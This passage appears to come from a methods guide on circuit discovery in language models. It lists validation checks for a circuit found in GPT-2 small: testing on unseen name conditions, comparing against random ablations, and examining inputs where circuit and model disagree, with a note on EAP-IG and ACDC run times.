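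3. Test the circuit on conditions that the search didn't use, such as rare names or a different name order. Compare it with a circuit found on those conditions. A clear advantage for each circuit on its own condition is better evidence of separate mechanisms than a difference in edges.
4. Compare the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating random circuits of the same size and mix of components, and from ablating circuits for unrelated tasks.
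5. Report the inputs on which the circuit and the model differ most, and look for what they have in common.

The last check is necessary because a circuit with a high average score can still fail completely on some prompts. If all the prompts it fails on have the same name order, the circuit may be missing a mechanism that the model uses only for that order. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which the indirect object circuit failed systematically on certain kinds of ordinary input.

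Repeating the extraction is quick with EAP-IG, but five runs of ACDC on GPT-2 small would take about 26 hours.
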